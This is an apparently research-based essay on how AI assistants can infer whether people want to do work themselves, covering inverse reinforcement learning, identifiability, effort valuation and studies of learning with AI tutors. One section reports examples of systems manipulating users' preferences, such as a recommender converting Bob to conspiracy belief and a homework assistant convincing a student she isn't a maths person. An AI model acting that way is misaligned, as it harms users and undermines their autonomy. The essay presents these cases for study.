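Discounting causes trouble because rewards that cancel out at one discount factor may not cancel out at another. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 values a point at the next step as much as 0.99 points now. Suppose we change her reward function by adding 990 points for reaching a half-finished speech and subtracting 1,000 at the next step. The later loss is worth exactly 990 points to her now, so the change doesn't affect her behaviour, and the system can't tell from what she does which of the two reward functions is hers. But with a factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980 points, so reaching a half-finished speech is worth 10 points, more than the quality of the best finished one.

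This is a worst case. No sensible system would be designed to favor such an odd reward function, and a designer can exclude many of them in advance. But as Skalse and Abate point out, that helps only if the true reward function isn't excluded too. Their theorems show that small errors in a model can ruin the inference, but they don't show that this usually happens.

Skalse and Abate (2024) treat this problem at greater length in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their analysis mostly assumes unlimited data, so collecting more of the same kind would not solve the problem. They cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of people led to large errors in practice and better models reduced them. They also cite a proof by Cao and others that observing someone in several environments can narrow down the possible rewards. For the woman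 with the speech, this could mean observing her with both a weak program and a strong one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for someone whose behaviour fits a reward function near the true one, perhaps because they are slightly mistaken about the goal. The reward function that the system learns from them does about as well in new environments as they do themselves. But the system must be able to represent that nearby reward function. If the model can only count effort against an option, no weights on quality and effort make the woman's choice of suggestions more than 35% likely.

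Her preferences may also be harder to infer because she is still learning. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that the way they choose stays the same over time. But someone who writes a few speeches will probably get better at it, and a system that assumed otherwise could mistake her growing skill for a growing wish to write.

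Asking the woman would be simpler if the system knew what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has robots ask for explanations because they can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a person cares little about something or wasn't paying attention to it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs a robot's questions at whatever earlier teaching left open, but assumes that the robot already has a list of features the person might care about. If the list doesn't include who writes the speech, the system may ask the woman whether she would like a funnier or shorter speech, but not whether she would like to write it herself.

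## Telling valued effort from unwanted effort, distrust and error

Once a designer has added the woman's share of the work to the model, the model can represent whether she wants to write part of her sister's wedding speech. Her choice of suggestions over a finished speech still has several possible explanations. She may want to contribute, but she may also expect the program's speech to be poor, have promised her sister to write it, or have misjudged how long the writing would take. More data may not show which of these explains her choice. An explanation is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would single it out. Much of what would be useful for an assistant to know about her isn't identifiable from her choices alone.

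### Why any preference fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

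They prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, provided the observer is free to pick the planner that goes with it. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. Suppose the woman takes the suggestions every time. These three explanations fit equally well:

| What she wants | How she plans |
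|---|---|
| Taking suggestions is worth 1, anything else 0 | She picks what is worth most to her |
| Taking suggestions is worth −1, anything else 0 | She picks what is worth least to her |
| Everything is worth 0 | She takes suggestions whatever she wants |

An assistant that accepted the top explanation would keep offering her suggestions. If it accepted the middle one, it would stop, and if it accepted the bottom one, it could do either. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

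Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. By this measure, reversing a sensible explanation adds almost no length, since it takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. The three explanations in the table are also close to the shortest possible. Every explanation contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and each of these three is only a few lines longer.

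Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of her would probably be longer, because it would have to describe her biases exactly. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. But the reversal alone shows that a system can't use simplicity to tell a woman who wants to contribute from one who wants the opposite. For that, it needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and it can't get these from observation.

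### How people manage anyway

In a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Russell accepted the logic of this argument but did not share its pessimism. Someone could claim that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so bad at pursuing his goals that he kept playing excellent moves and celebrating by mistake. Russell replied that the word "preference" loses its meaning if a person never takes an obvious opportunity to get what he supposedly wants. He would assume "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

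This is a normative assumption, though hardly anyone would dispute it. It rules out the possibility that the woman always picks what she likes least, because choosing from three options is easy. It doesn't help us tell whether she wants to contribute or distrusts the program, since either would be a sensible reason to take the suggestions.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic too. In a follow-up, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People make similar assumptions about one another, and mostly agree on when someone is angry or too drunk to think straight, so a designer could try to extract those assumptions and build them in. A commenter objected that the assumptions would be just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but thought neither task was hopeless if researchers looked at more than behaviour.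 Two programs that always give the same answers can compute them differently, which may justify attributing different preferences to them. He admitted that applying this to human brains is still close to science fiction.

Inferring preferences also works well in some large applications. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16–24%. The inference is easier because most people who ask for directions want to reach their destination. A cyclist who takes the hilly road is harder to interpret, because she may be avoiding traffic or may like the climb.

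### Learning how someone makes mistakes

Designers could avoid guessing at a person's biases by having the system learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misjudges the time and misses the deadline despite working late nights. A system that wrongly blamed the late nights on short-sightedness might conclude that she enjoys them and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

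They tested the idea on simulated people walking around small grid maps with rewards on seven squares. Some of these people planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or overcautious. Half the versions also made random errors. The system inferred where the rewards were, and then a perfect planner acted on its conclusions:

| How the system modelled the person | Average share of the possible reward |
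|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned the planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned both at once, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned both at once, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from the theorem. With nothing to tie it to sensible planning, the system learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it was the best at predicting their moves on new maps with the same rewards. For the perfect planners, it got 72% of the moves right, against 64% for the version in the row above. So good predictions alone don't show that a system has learned someone's preferences.

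Both successful versions assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. One also had to assume that people plan fairly well, and the other learned from 7,000 examples in which the rewards were already known. Both relied on a neural network that only approximated planning, which made them less accurate. For the simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the learned planners reached about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, although better networks would reduce the loss.

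Nobody has shown that the method works on real people's wishes to do things themselves. In these maps, rewards belonged to places, not actions, so the system couldn't have represented someone who enjoyed the walk. But a designer could try adapting the approach with known rewards. When the woman looks up the venue's phone number, she probably just wants the number. The system could learn from errands like this how often she overlooks a quicker method, then allow for similar oversights when she writes the speech.

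### What choices reveal about effort

Even if the woman never makes a mistake, her choices don't show how she feels about the work. Suppose each hour of writing costs her c, in tiredness and lost free time, and is worth a to her because she values having done it. If the text would be the same either way, then writing for e hours instead of delegating is worth

(a − c) × e

Her choices reveal only the difference a − c. A woman with a = 1 and c = 4 and another with a = 8 and c = 11 both lose 3 for every hour they write, so both will keep delegating, and observing them for longer won't tell them apart.

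A system that only has to predict whether each woman will delegate the next speech doesn't need the two numbers separately, but it does if something changes one number and not the other. Suppose a better editing program makes an hour of writing half as burdensome without taking over any of the writing. The first woman would still lose 1 an hour and would go on delegating, but the second would gain 2.5 and start writing her own speeches. An assistant that had taken the second woman's earlier delegation as a sign that she didn't care about the work would have no reason to offer her the program.

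One way to separate the two numbers is to compare work on her own project with equal work on someone else's. Suppose she would pay £5 to spend an hour writing her own speech rather than have a program write the identical text, so a − c is £5. She wants £12 to spend an hour on the same kind of writing for a stranger. If she gets nothing from the stranger's speech except the money, then c is £12 and a is £17.

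This assumes that an hour's work costs her the same in both cases, and that she places no value on working on the stranger's speech. Either assumption could be wrong. She may find her own speech less tiring because she is absorbed in it, and if an hour on it costs her only £9, then a is £14. If she enjoys helping strangers and values that at £3 an hour, the true cost of an hour's work is £15 and a is £20.

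Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem, because the probabilities in the Boltzmann model depend only on differences between values. Rawat and Rust explain that to recover the values themselves, researchers often assume they already know the reward for one action in each situation, an assumption they call an anchor. A study of people reading serial fiction, for instance, assumed that quitting was worth zero. In the speech example, the anchor is the assumption that the stranger's speech is worth nothing to the woman apart from the pay. If an anchor is wrong, the model can still fit her past behaviour perfectly but fail to predict what she does when her circumstances change.

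### Reading value from effort

People usually assume that effort is a cost. If a friend drives four hours to a concert, we conclude that she really wanted to go. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and others call this reasoning the naive utility calculus. Observers assume that a person chooses whatever gives her the greatest reward after subtracting the cost, so they infer that her goal is worth at least the effort she puts into it.

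Babies seem to reason this way too. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed animations to 80 infants in three experiments. In one, a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Then it appeared on level ground between the two shapes. The babies looked for an average of 28 seconds when it went to the square and 22 seconds when it went to the triangle. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so they apparently expected the circle to prefer the triangle. Results were similar with steeper ramps and wider gaps. *Dangerous Ground* reports that one-year-olds also seem to take danger into account.

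A circle that enjoyed jumping would be unlikely to refuse the highest barrier, so the refusals gave the babies good reason to treat the effort as unwanted. Someone who sees the woman spend three evenings on her speech has no such evidence. If writing is only unwanted effort to her, the evenings show that she cares a great deal about the quality of the speech, and she might welcome a better one from the program. But if she values the writing itself, the time she spent may be very weak evidence of how much the quality matters to her.

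The finding in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* is similarly ambiguous. The toddlers may have preferred these helpers because a harder task creates a greater need for help, or because they inferred that someone attempting a steeper hill has more to gain from reaching the top. An assistant that reasoned either way would hurry to help with the hardest part of the speech, which could be the part the woman most wants to write herself.

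Children at play often choose to make more effort than they need to. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch pencils and stickers, one as a favour to an adult and the other as a game. In the game, 66% did it the hard way, for example by reaching for a pencil stuck high on the wall when there was a cup of pencils on the desk, compared with 18% when it was a favour. The stickers were in the middle of a spiral path marked on the floor. All the children who fetched them as a favour walked straight there, but one child who was playing went round the spiral five times.

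The naive utility calculus implies that that child either wanted the stickers enormously or failed to notice the short way. The other results make confusion an unlikely explanation. Of the 12 children who didn't go straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, and everyone who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. In a later search game, 30 of 40 children chose to look in the larger of two places, and 21 of those 30 correctly said the smaller one would be easier. They knowingly chose a harder task and then did it efficiently. An assistant could look for the same combination. If the woman knows the program could write her speech in seconds and still works carefully on her own version, she is probably not making a mistake.

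The experiments also suggest that effort doesn't have a fixed value per hour. Children who took a detour in the game mostly avoided one when doing a favour, and Chu and Schulz point out that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. They suggest that the pleasure may come from choosing the extra effort oneself. Alternatively, the children may have inferred from the invitation to play that a detour was part of the game. Either way, a system that measured how much someone values effort in one setting couldn't safely assume the same figure in another.

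### When distrust explains the choice better

In the earlier calculations for the wedding speech, the woman expected the program to write a speech worth 9. A rival model leaves out her wish to contribute and supposes instead that she expects its speech to be worth only 4. Writing alone is then worth 2 to her, using suggestions 6 and delegating 4. With β = 1, the probability that she uses suggestions is

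exp(6) / [exp(2) + exp(6) + exp(4)] = 0.867

In the model where she wishes to contribute, her choice had a probability of only 0.619, so the choice favours distrust by 1.4 to 1. Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can often explain the same choice, as they do here. In one of Armstrong's examples, a poker player who calls a bet may want money and expect to win, or be in love with her opponent and expect to lose to him.

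To separate the two explanations, a designer can change what the woman believes. Suppose she reads the program's finished speech, rates it 9, and then chooses again. If distrust was her only reason for using suggestions, she should now delegate. If she chooses suggestions a second time, the probabilities are:

| | Distrust only | Wish to contribute only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions, before reading the draft | 0.867 | 0.619 | 0.689 |
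| Suggestions again, after rating it 9 | 0.047 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Both choices together | 0.041 | 0.384 | 0.427 |

Together, the two choices favor the wish to contribute over distrust by about 9 to 1. If she had delegated the second time, they would have favored distrust by 13 to 1. The last column shows that the choices reveal almost nothing about whether she also distrusted the program at the start, but an assistant has less need to know this once she has read the draft.

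Showing the woman the draft settles what she believes, so her choice can reveal what she wants. Economists sometimes do the reverse, assuming what people want in order to infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, and inferred from the players' serves which serves they believed would win.

The method works only if her rating covers everything she cares about. She might give the text a 9 and still worry that the guests will find out who wrote it, or that the software company will keep her family stories. She might also choose suggestions again out of habit. One good draft doesn't prove that the next will be good, so her distrust could return when she has to write a eulogy.

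### A trial that separates deciding from doing

A designer could measure these preferences more directly in a trial where participants prepare short speeches. For each paragraph, the participant names two stories she would be equally happy to tell. Either she or the program picks one, and either she or the program writes it up, which gives four arrangements.

Because she likes the stories equally, she has no practical reason to care who picks. The writing comparison needs more preparation. Judges who don't know who wrote what could rate practice paragraphs by her and by the program, and the researchers could adjust the program until its ratings matched hers. They should then show her the paragraphs and ratings, and ask how good she expects the writing to be under each arrangement. If she doesn't believe the program writes as well as she does, distrust is still a possible explanation.

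After trying all four arrangements, she states how much she would pay for each one, compared with leaving everything to the program. She can also name a negative price, meaning that she would need compensation. A random draw sets the actual price, as in the lottery experiments. Her answers might look like this, with invented figures:

| | The program writes | She writes |
|---|---|---|
| The program picks the story | £0 | £2 |
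| She picks the story | £3 | £7 |

Picking the story is worth £3 to her when the program writes, and writing is worth £2 when the program picks. Doing both is worth £7, £2 more than the sum, so she values the writing more when she has chosen the story. If Chu and Schulz are right that people enjoy effort they have chosen, this pattern could be common. If an assistant picked the stories and left the writing to such a person, the writing would lose much of its value to her.

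The prices for writing already take her effort into account, so they measure a − c for the whole paragraph. Under the assumptions described earlier, the researchers could estimate a separately by adding a condition in which she writes paragraphs for a stranger's speech.

She may also want to write because the practice will be useful later. The researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they will have to write another speech without help at the end of the study, with a prize for a good one, and tell the other half that they won't. If people pay more to write only when they expect a second speech, they are paying for the practice.

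The experiment needs a similar control for other people's opinions. Researchers could tell half of each group that the audience will learn who chose the stories and who wrote the words, and tell the other half that nobody will find out. If participants value writing the speech themselves only when the audience will know, they wanted credit or feared embarrassment. If they also value it in private, part of the reason may still be pride, since a participant who wrote her own speech knows that she did. The experiment doesn't need to control for pride, because taking pride in one's own work is a large part of an achievement preference.

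### What would still be unidentified

A trial like this would still depend on assumptions that its own data can't test. Rawat and Rust show how little a good fit proves. If a researcher defines someone's reward for each action as the logarithm of how often she picks it, the resulting model fits her behaviour perfectly, whatever she wants.

A researcher who observed the woman using both a weak writing program and a strong one could in principle identify her rewards up to a constant, but only if the woman knows which program is which and the researcher has the right model of how she chooses. Rawat and Rust also report relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from failing to find the best option or from mistaken beliefs. Participants in a trial would sometimes make both kinds of error.

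Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances remain valid even when the rewards behind them can't be identified. A designer can safely rely on those predictions, but not on ones that change with the choice of anchor.

A trial also tests only the rival explanations that its designers thought of. Russell points out that people make most choices within earlier commitments, which an observer may not know about. If the woman promised her sister to write the speech herself, she might pay to write it even in private, with no further speeches to practise for and a program she fully trusts. The researchers would record a strong wish to contribute. Her sister could test that by releasing her from the promise. The woman might then be relieved to hand the whole speech to the program.

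## When choices, stated wishes and later judgement disagree

The woman who had promised her sister a speech did work she would rather have handed over, but people also hand over work they would rather have done themselves. For example, a student tells a chatbot in September that she wants to learn algebra. In October she pastes in a homework problem and asks for the full solution. In November she does badly in a test and wishes she hadn't asked for the solution.

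The Boltzmann model allows for random slips, but it can't represent this as a lapse. If she asks for solutions on most evenings, a system using the model will infer that she prefers them, whatever she said in September.

### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, desires about one's own desires. The student has a first-order desire for the solution. She may also wish that her desire to understand algebra were the stronger one when she is tired. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug and hates being driven by the craving. Another addict is just as dependent but doesn't mind. Both take the drug, so their behaviour doesn't show which of them would welcome help to stop.

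A preference for achievement can exist at either level. Some people enjoy working out problems, and an assistant can see that from what they do. Others dislike it but wish they were more willing, and that wish may hardly affect their behaviour.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a similar conflict in social media use. They compare it to a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

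In the model, a user looks at one item after another, such as videos. After each one, her impulsive self wants the next with probability p, and if so she watches it without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides. The reflective self benefits from the items until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. As long as she finds visiting worthwhile, her average session works out at

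1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first part counts the items her reflective self wanted, and the second counts the extra ones. With q = 0.9 and p = 0, she watches ten items on average and wanted all of them. With q = 0.5 and p = 8/9, she also watches ten, but wanted only two. If a wanted item is worth 6 to her and watching any item takes time worth 1, the first visit leaves her 50 better off and the second only 2.

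A site that judges its success by the length of visits would rate the two equally, and might then make its videos more tempting. If p rose to 0.92 in the second case, a visit would average 13.5 items and leave her worse off by 1.5, so she would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. In their model, the site is run only to make people happy, and it fails because its operators assume that people choose what they want.

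They count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. The assumption seems right for eating potato chips, but some people's reflective selves are too strict and would have them study at midnight even with a fever.

### Experiments on practising with AI

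The student's choice of help may also affect how much she learns. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some practised without AI. Others had one of two tutors based on GPT-4: GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with students who had no AI:

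| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Even the better tutor taught students no more than they learned on their own, but a company that looked only at the practice sessions would have thought both tutors a great success. The students may not have noticed either, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. If an assistant had asked them afterwards whether its help had been good for them, many would probably have said yes.

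Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the chatbot users averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The chatbot users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

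Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, so a rating of enjoyment would have missed the difference, although those without AI did report learning more. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the chatbot:

| How they used it | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
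| It repeatedly checked or fixed their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with. Still, the groups that scored 39% and 86% both let the chatbot write the code. A record of who wrote each line, like the one proposed for the wedding speech, would look the same for both.

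The programmers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to care about learning the Trio library. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Someone who had set out to learn Trio might have used the chatbot more carefully, with less harm to their learning.

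A newer and larger set of trials suggests that the average loss can be much smaller. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems online, some with GPT-5, and then took the AI away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But they had excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. In the second experiment, they screened people beforehand, without AI. Among the remaining 585, those who had used AI solved 71%, against 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

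In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had similar scores before the experiment, but the AI users had chosen how to use it.

In other experiments, though, people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more by the next day than people who practised without one, despite putting in less effort. They may have learned from the tool's examples, since people can see most of what makes a cover letter good by reading it. The bare answer to a fraction problem shows almost nothing about how to reach it. So the harm probably depends on whether someone can learn the skill by studying a finished result. All of these experiments were short, and they mostly show people learning less than they could have,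 not losing skills they already had.

### Three points now, one point later

How much this matters to the student depends on whether she will face such problems again. Suppose the solution saves her time and frustration worth 3 tonight. Because she misses the practice, she does worse by 1 on each of the next five occasions when she has to solve a similar problem. If all five occasions arise, the help leaves her worse off by 2. If she is about to drop mathematics, she gains 3. With exactly three more occasions she breaks even. If each of the five has a probability r of arising, the help is worth an average of

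3 − 5r

which is positive as long as r is below 0.6. For the woman writing a speech for her only sister's wedding, r is close to zero. An assistant can ask about this directly, and "Will this be in the exam?" is a much easier question than how much someone values learning. The sum treats skill only as a means, though. If the student also wants to understand algebra for its own sake, the help costs her more, even if she never uses algebra again.

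The same numbers can explain why she changes her mind, even if her preferences follow the same rule throughout. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so they often abandon a plan when the moment comes. Say the student expects all five occasions to arise, but counts everything in the future at half its value. In September the help and its costs are both in the future, so the help is worth 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and she says she doesn't want solutions. On the October evening she counts the 3 in full, so the help is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and she asks for one. By November only the costs are left.

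Other students would make the same request for different reasons. One no longer needs algebra and loses nothing. Another believes, like many of the Turkish students, that she is learning as much as ever. Telling her that she is learning less might change her mind, but it wouldn't help the student who already knows this and is just tired.

A short trial could also miss the harm. Suppose the student asks for a solution every time, and the losses add up even when she has help. She gains 3 points the first time, 2 the second, 1 the third and none the fourth, then loses 1 the fifth time and 2 every time after that. Her running total stays positive until the eighth time. After a trial with five homework problems, she would appear to be 5 points better off.

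### What someone reveals while she is still learning

An assistant will often observe the student while she is still learning what kind of help suits her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can and can't infer from two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may choose badly at first, but her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. If the observer always guesses that her last choice was the best option, its guesses will lose only slightly more in total than her own choices did.

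However, the observer can't always tell how much she values the other options. If she asks for a hint every time, hints may be worth 1 to her and solutions 0, or both may be worth the same. It is therefore unclear whether a solution would do just as well when the assistant can't produce a good hint.

A learner who fits the Boltzmann model reveals more about her preferences, because she still sometimes tries the less attractive options. If β is 1 and she ends up asking for hints 73% of the time and solutions 27%, hints are worth 1 more to her than solutions. Her early, uninformed choices matter less as later ones accumulate. This inference requires the observer to know β.

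An observer can also infer her preferences better if it expects her to learn. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated learners crossing a small grid while an observer tried to identify their reward function from 25 candidates. After 181 crossings, an observer that assumed fixed behaviour gave the right function barely more than the 4% probability it had started with. An observer that expected learning did much better, even when it was moderately wrong about how the learners learned.

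Changes in behaviour can reveal preferences that settled habits don't. Giles and Chan describe a choice between two actions, one meant to produce an apple and the other a banana, but each equally likely to produce either fruit. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes, but a beginner who gets an apple and then repeats the action shows that she likes apples. Similarly, if the student reads a full solution one evening and asks for only a hint the next, the switch may reveal more about what she wants than either request alone.

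### When the assistant can change what she wants

Both of these studies assume that the person's true reward function stays the same while she learns. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, an AI system's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as the world, and her reward function depends on her state of mind.

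Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob would rate being shown one at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, because by the third showing it is 100 points ahead of where it would be if it had left him alone. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

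The system could instead judge everything by the reward function Bob had at the start. That protects him if he started as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise lose interest. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages them.

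A homework assistant that maximised the student's satisfaction each evening might do best by convincing her that she isn't a maths person. She would stop wanting to learn algebra and be delighted to get the solutions. She also wouldn't regret this in November, so even an assistant that waited for her later judgement would detect no problem.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. The mathematics alone can't separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers could describe Bob's conversion or a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love algebra.

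### Which judgement should count

A person's stated wishes, choices and later judgement often agree, so an assistant needn't choose between them. Someone who needs one calculation for a form she will never fill in again will want the answer beforehand, ask for it at the time and be glad of it later. The three disagree mainly when help has drawbacks that appear later or when it changes the person.

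The simplest standard is what the student asks for now. She may know things the assistant doesn't, for example that she is ill or has already understood the topic. But an assistant can influence the choices it then satisfies, as Bob's case shows, so her requests can't be the only test of whether it serves her well.

The student's statement in September has the advantage that she had no problem in front of her when she made it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant holds Alice to her first request, it overrides a later one that she may have made knowing more about her health and her life. A stated wish may also be less sincere than it sounds, because it is easy for the student to say that she wants to learn, and students are expected to say it.

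Reflective endorsement, the approval the student would give after informed thought, avoids some of these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it a partial solution. It works when people's preferences change because they learn new facts or discover what they like, so it suits students who overestimate how much they are learning. The student's regret in November is not quite reflective endorsement. She regrets asking partly because the test went badly, but a fair judgement would consider only what she could have known in October.

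The main difficulty is that informed thought may not settle these disagreements. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet. Even if Derek knew all of this in advance, there might be no further fact that settled whether his later judgement should outweigh his ambition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that when someone's values really change, the new ones needn't be better informed than the old.

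Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of what matters to someone but not the final standard. A system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. Chatbot raters already work somewhat like this, since they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, who admits when they are unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and lets a person's values develop without manipulation.

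Roles explain why her school's algebra tutor should give the student hints, while a general assistant should just give her the answer when she asks it to split a restaurant bill. They are less helpful when she asks the general assistant for a homework solution. A good assistant respects her autonomy, which favours giving her the solution, but also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, which favours a hint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give definitive norms and that society will have to decide on them. They also list maths homework among the tasks where people usually know how to weigh competing considerations. That may be true of whether an answer should be short or thorough, but the student has given three different answers about how to weigh an easy evening against learning algebra.

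## Deciding how much help to give

When the student asks for the full solution, an assistant has to respond in some way, even if nobody can settle which of her three answers should count. It has more choices than solving the problem or refusing. With the wedding speech, for example, a program could do any of these:

| Level of help | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Waits while the woman writes |
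| Hint | Points out that the second story drags, without offering any words |
| Suggest | Offers a sentence that she can take or leave |
| Do part | Writes the thanks to the guests and leaves her the stories |
| Do everything | Writes the whole speech |
| Ask | Finds out how much of the speech she wants to write |

Giving more help doesn't always take away more of what a person values. If someone writing a speech cares only about writing the stories herself, a program can write the thanks without taking away anything she values, while suggesting a single punchline might. Unlike the other options, asking her a question adds nothing to the speech, so it is useful only if her answer could change what the program does next.

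### Choosing without knowing what she wants

In an assistance game, the machine calculates how much each option would be worth under each thing the person might want. It then averages each option's values, weighted by how likely the person is to want each thing, and picks the option with the highest average.

Suppose the woman has read the program's full draft and still chosen suggestions, which rules out distrust, and the system's belief that she values contributing, p, has risen to 0.77 as before. She next has to write a toast for her parents' anniversary, and the options are worth the same as before:

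| Option | If she wants only a good text for little effort | If she also values contributing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes alone | 2 | 10 | 2 + 8p |
| The program suggests | 6 | 10.8 | 6 + 4.8p |
| The program writes everything | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Writing alone is never the best option, because suggestions are worth more to her in both cases. Suggestions beat full delegation when 4.8p is more than 3, or p is above 0.625. Here p is 0.77, so the program should offer suggestions, which are worth about 9.7. The threshold is above one half because she loses more when the program makes her work and she only wanted a text (3) than when it takes over and she wanted to contribute (1.8).

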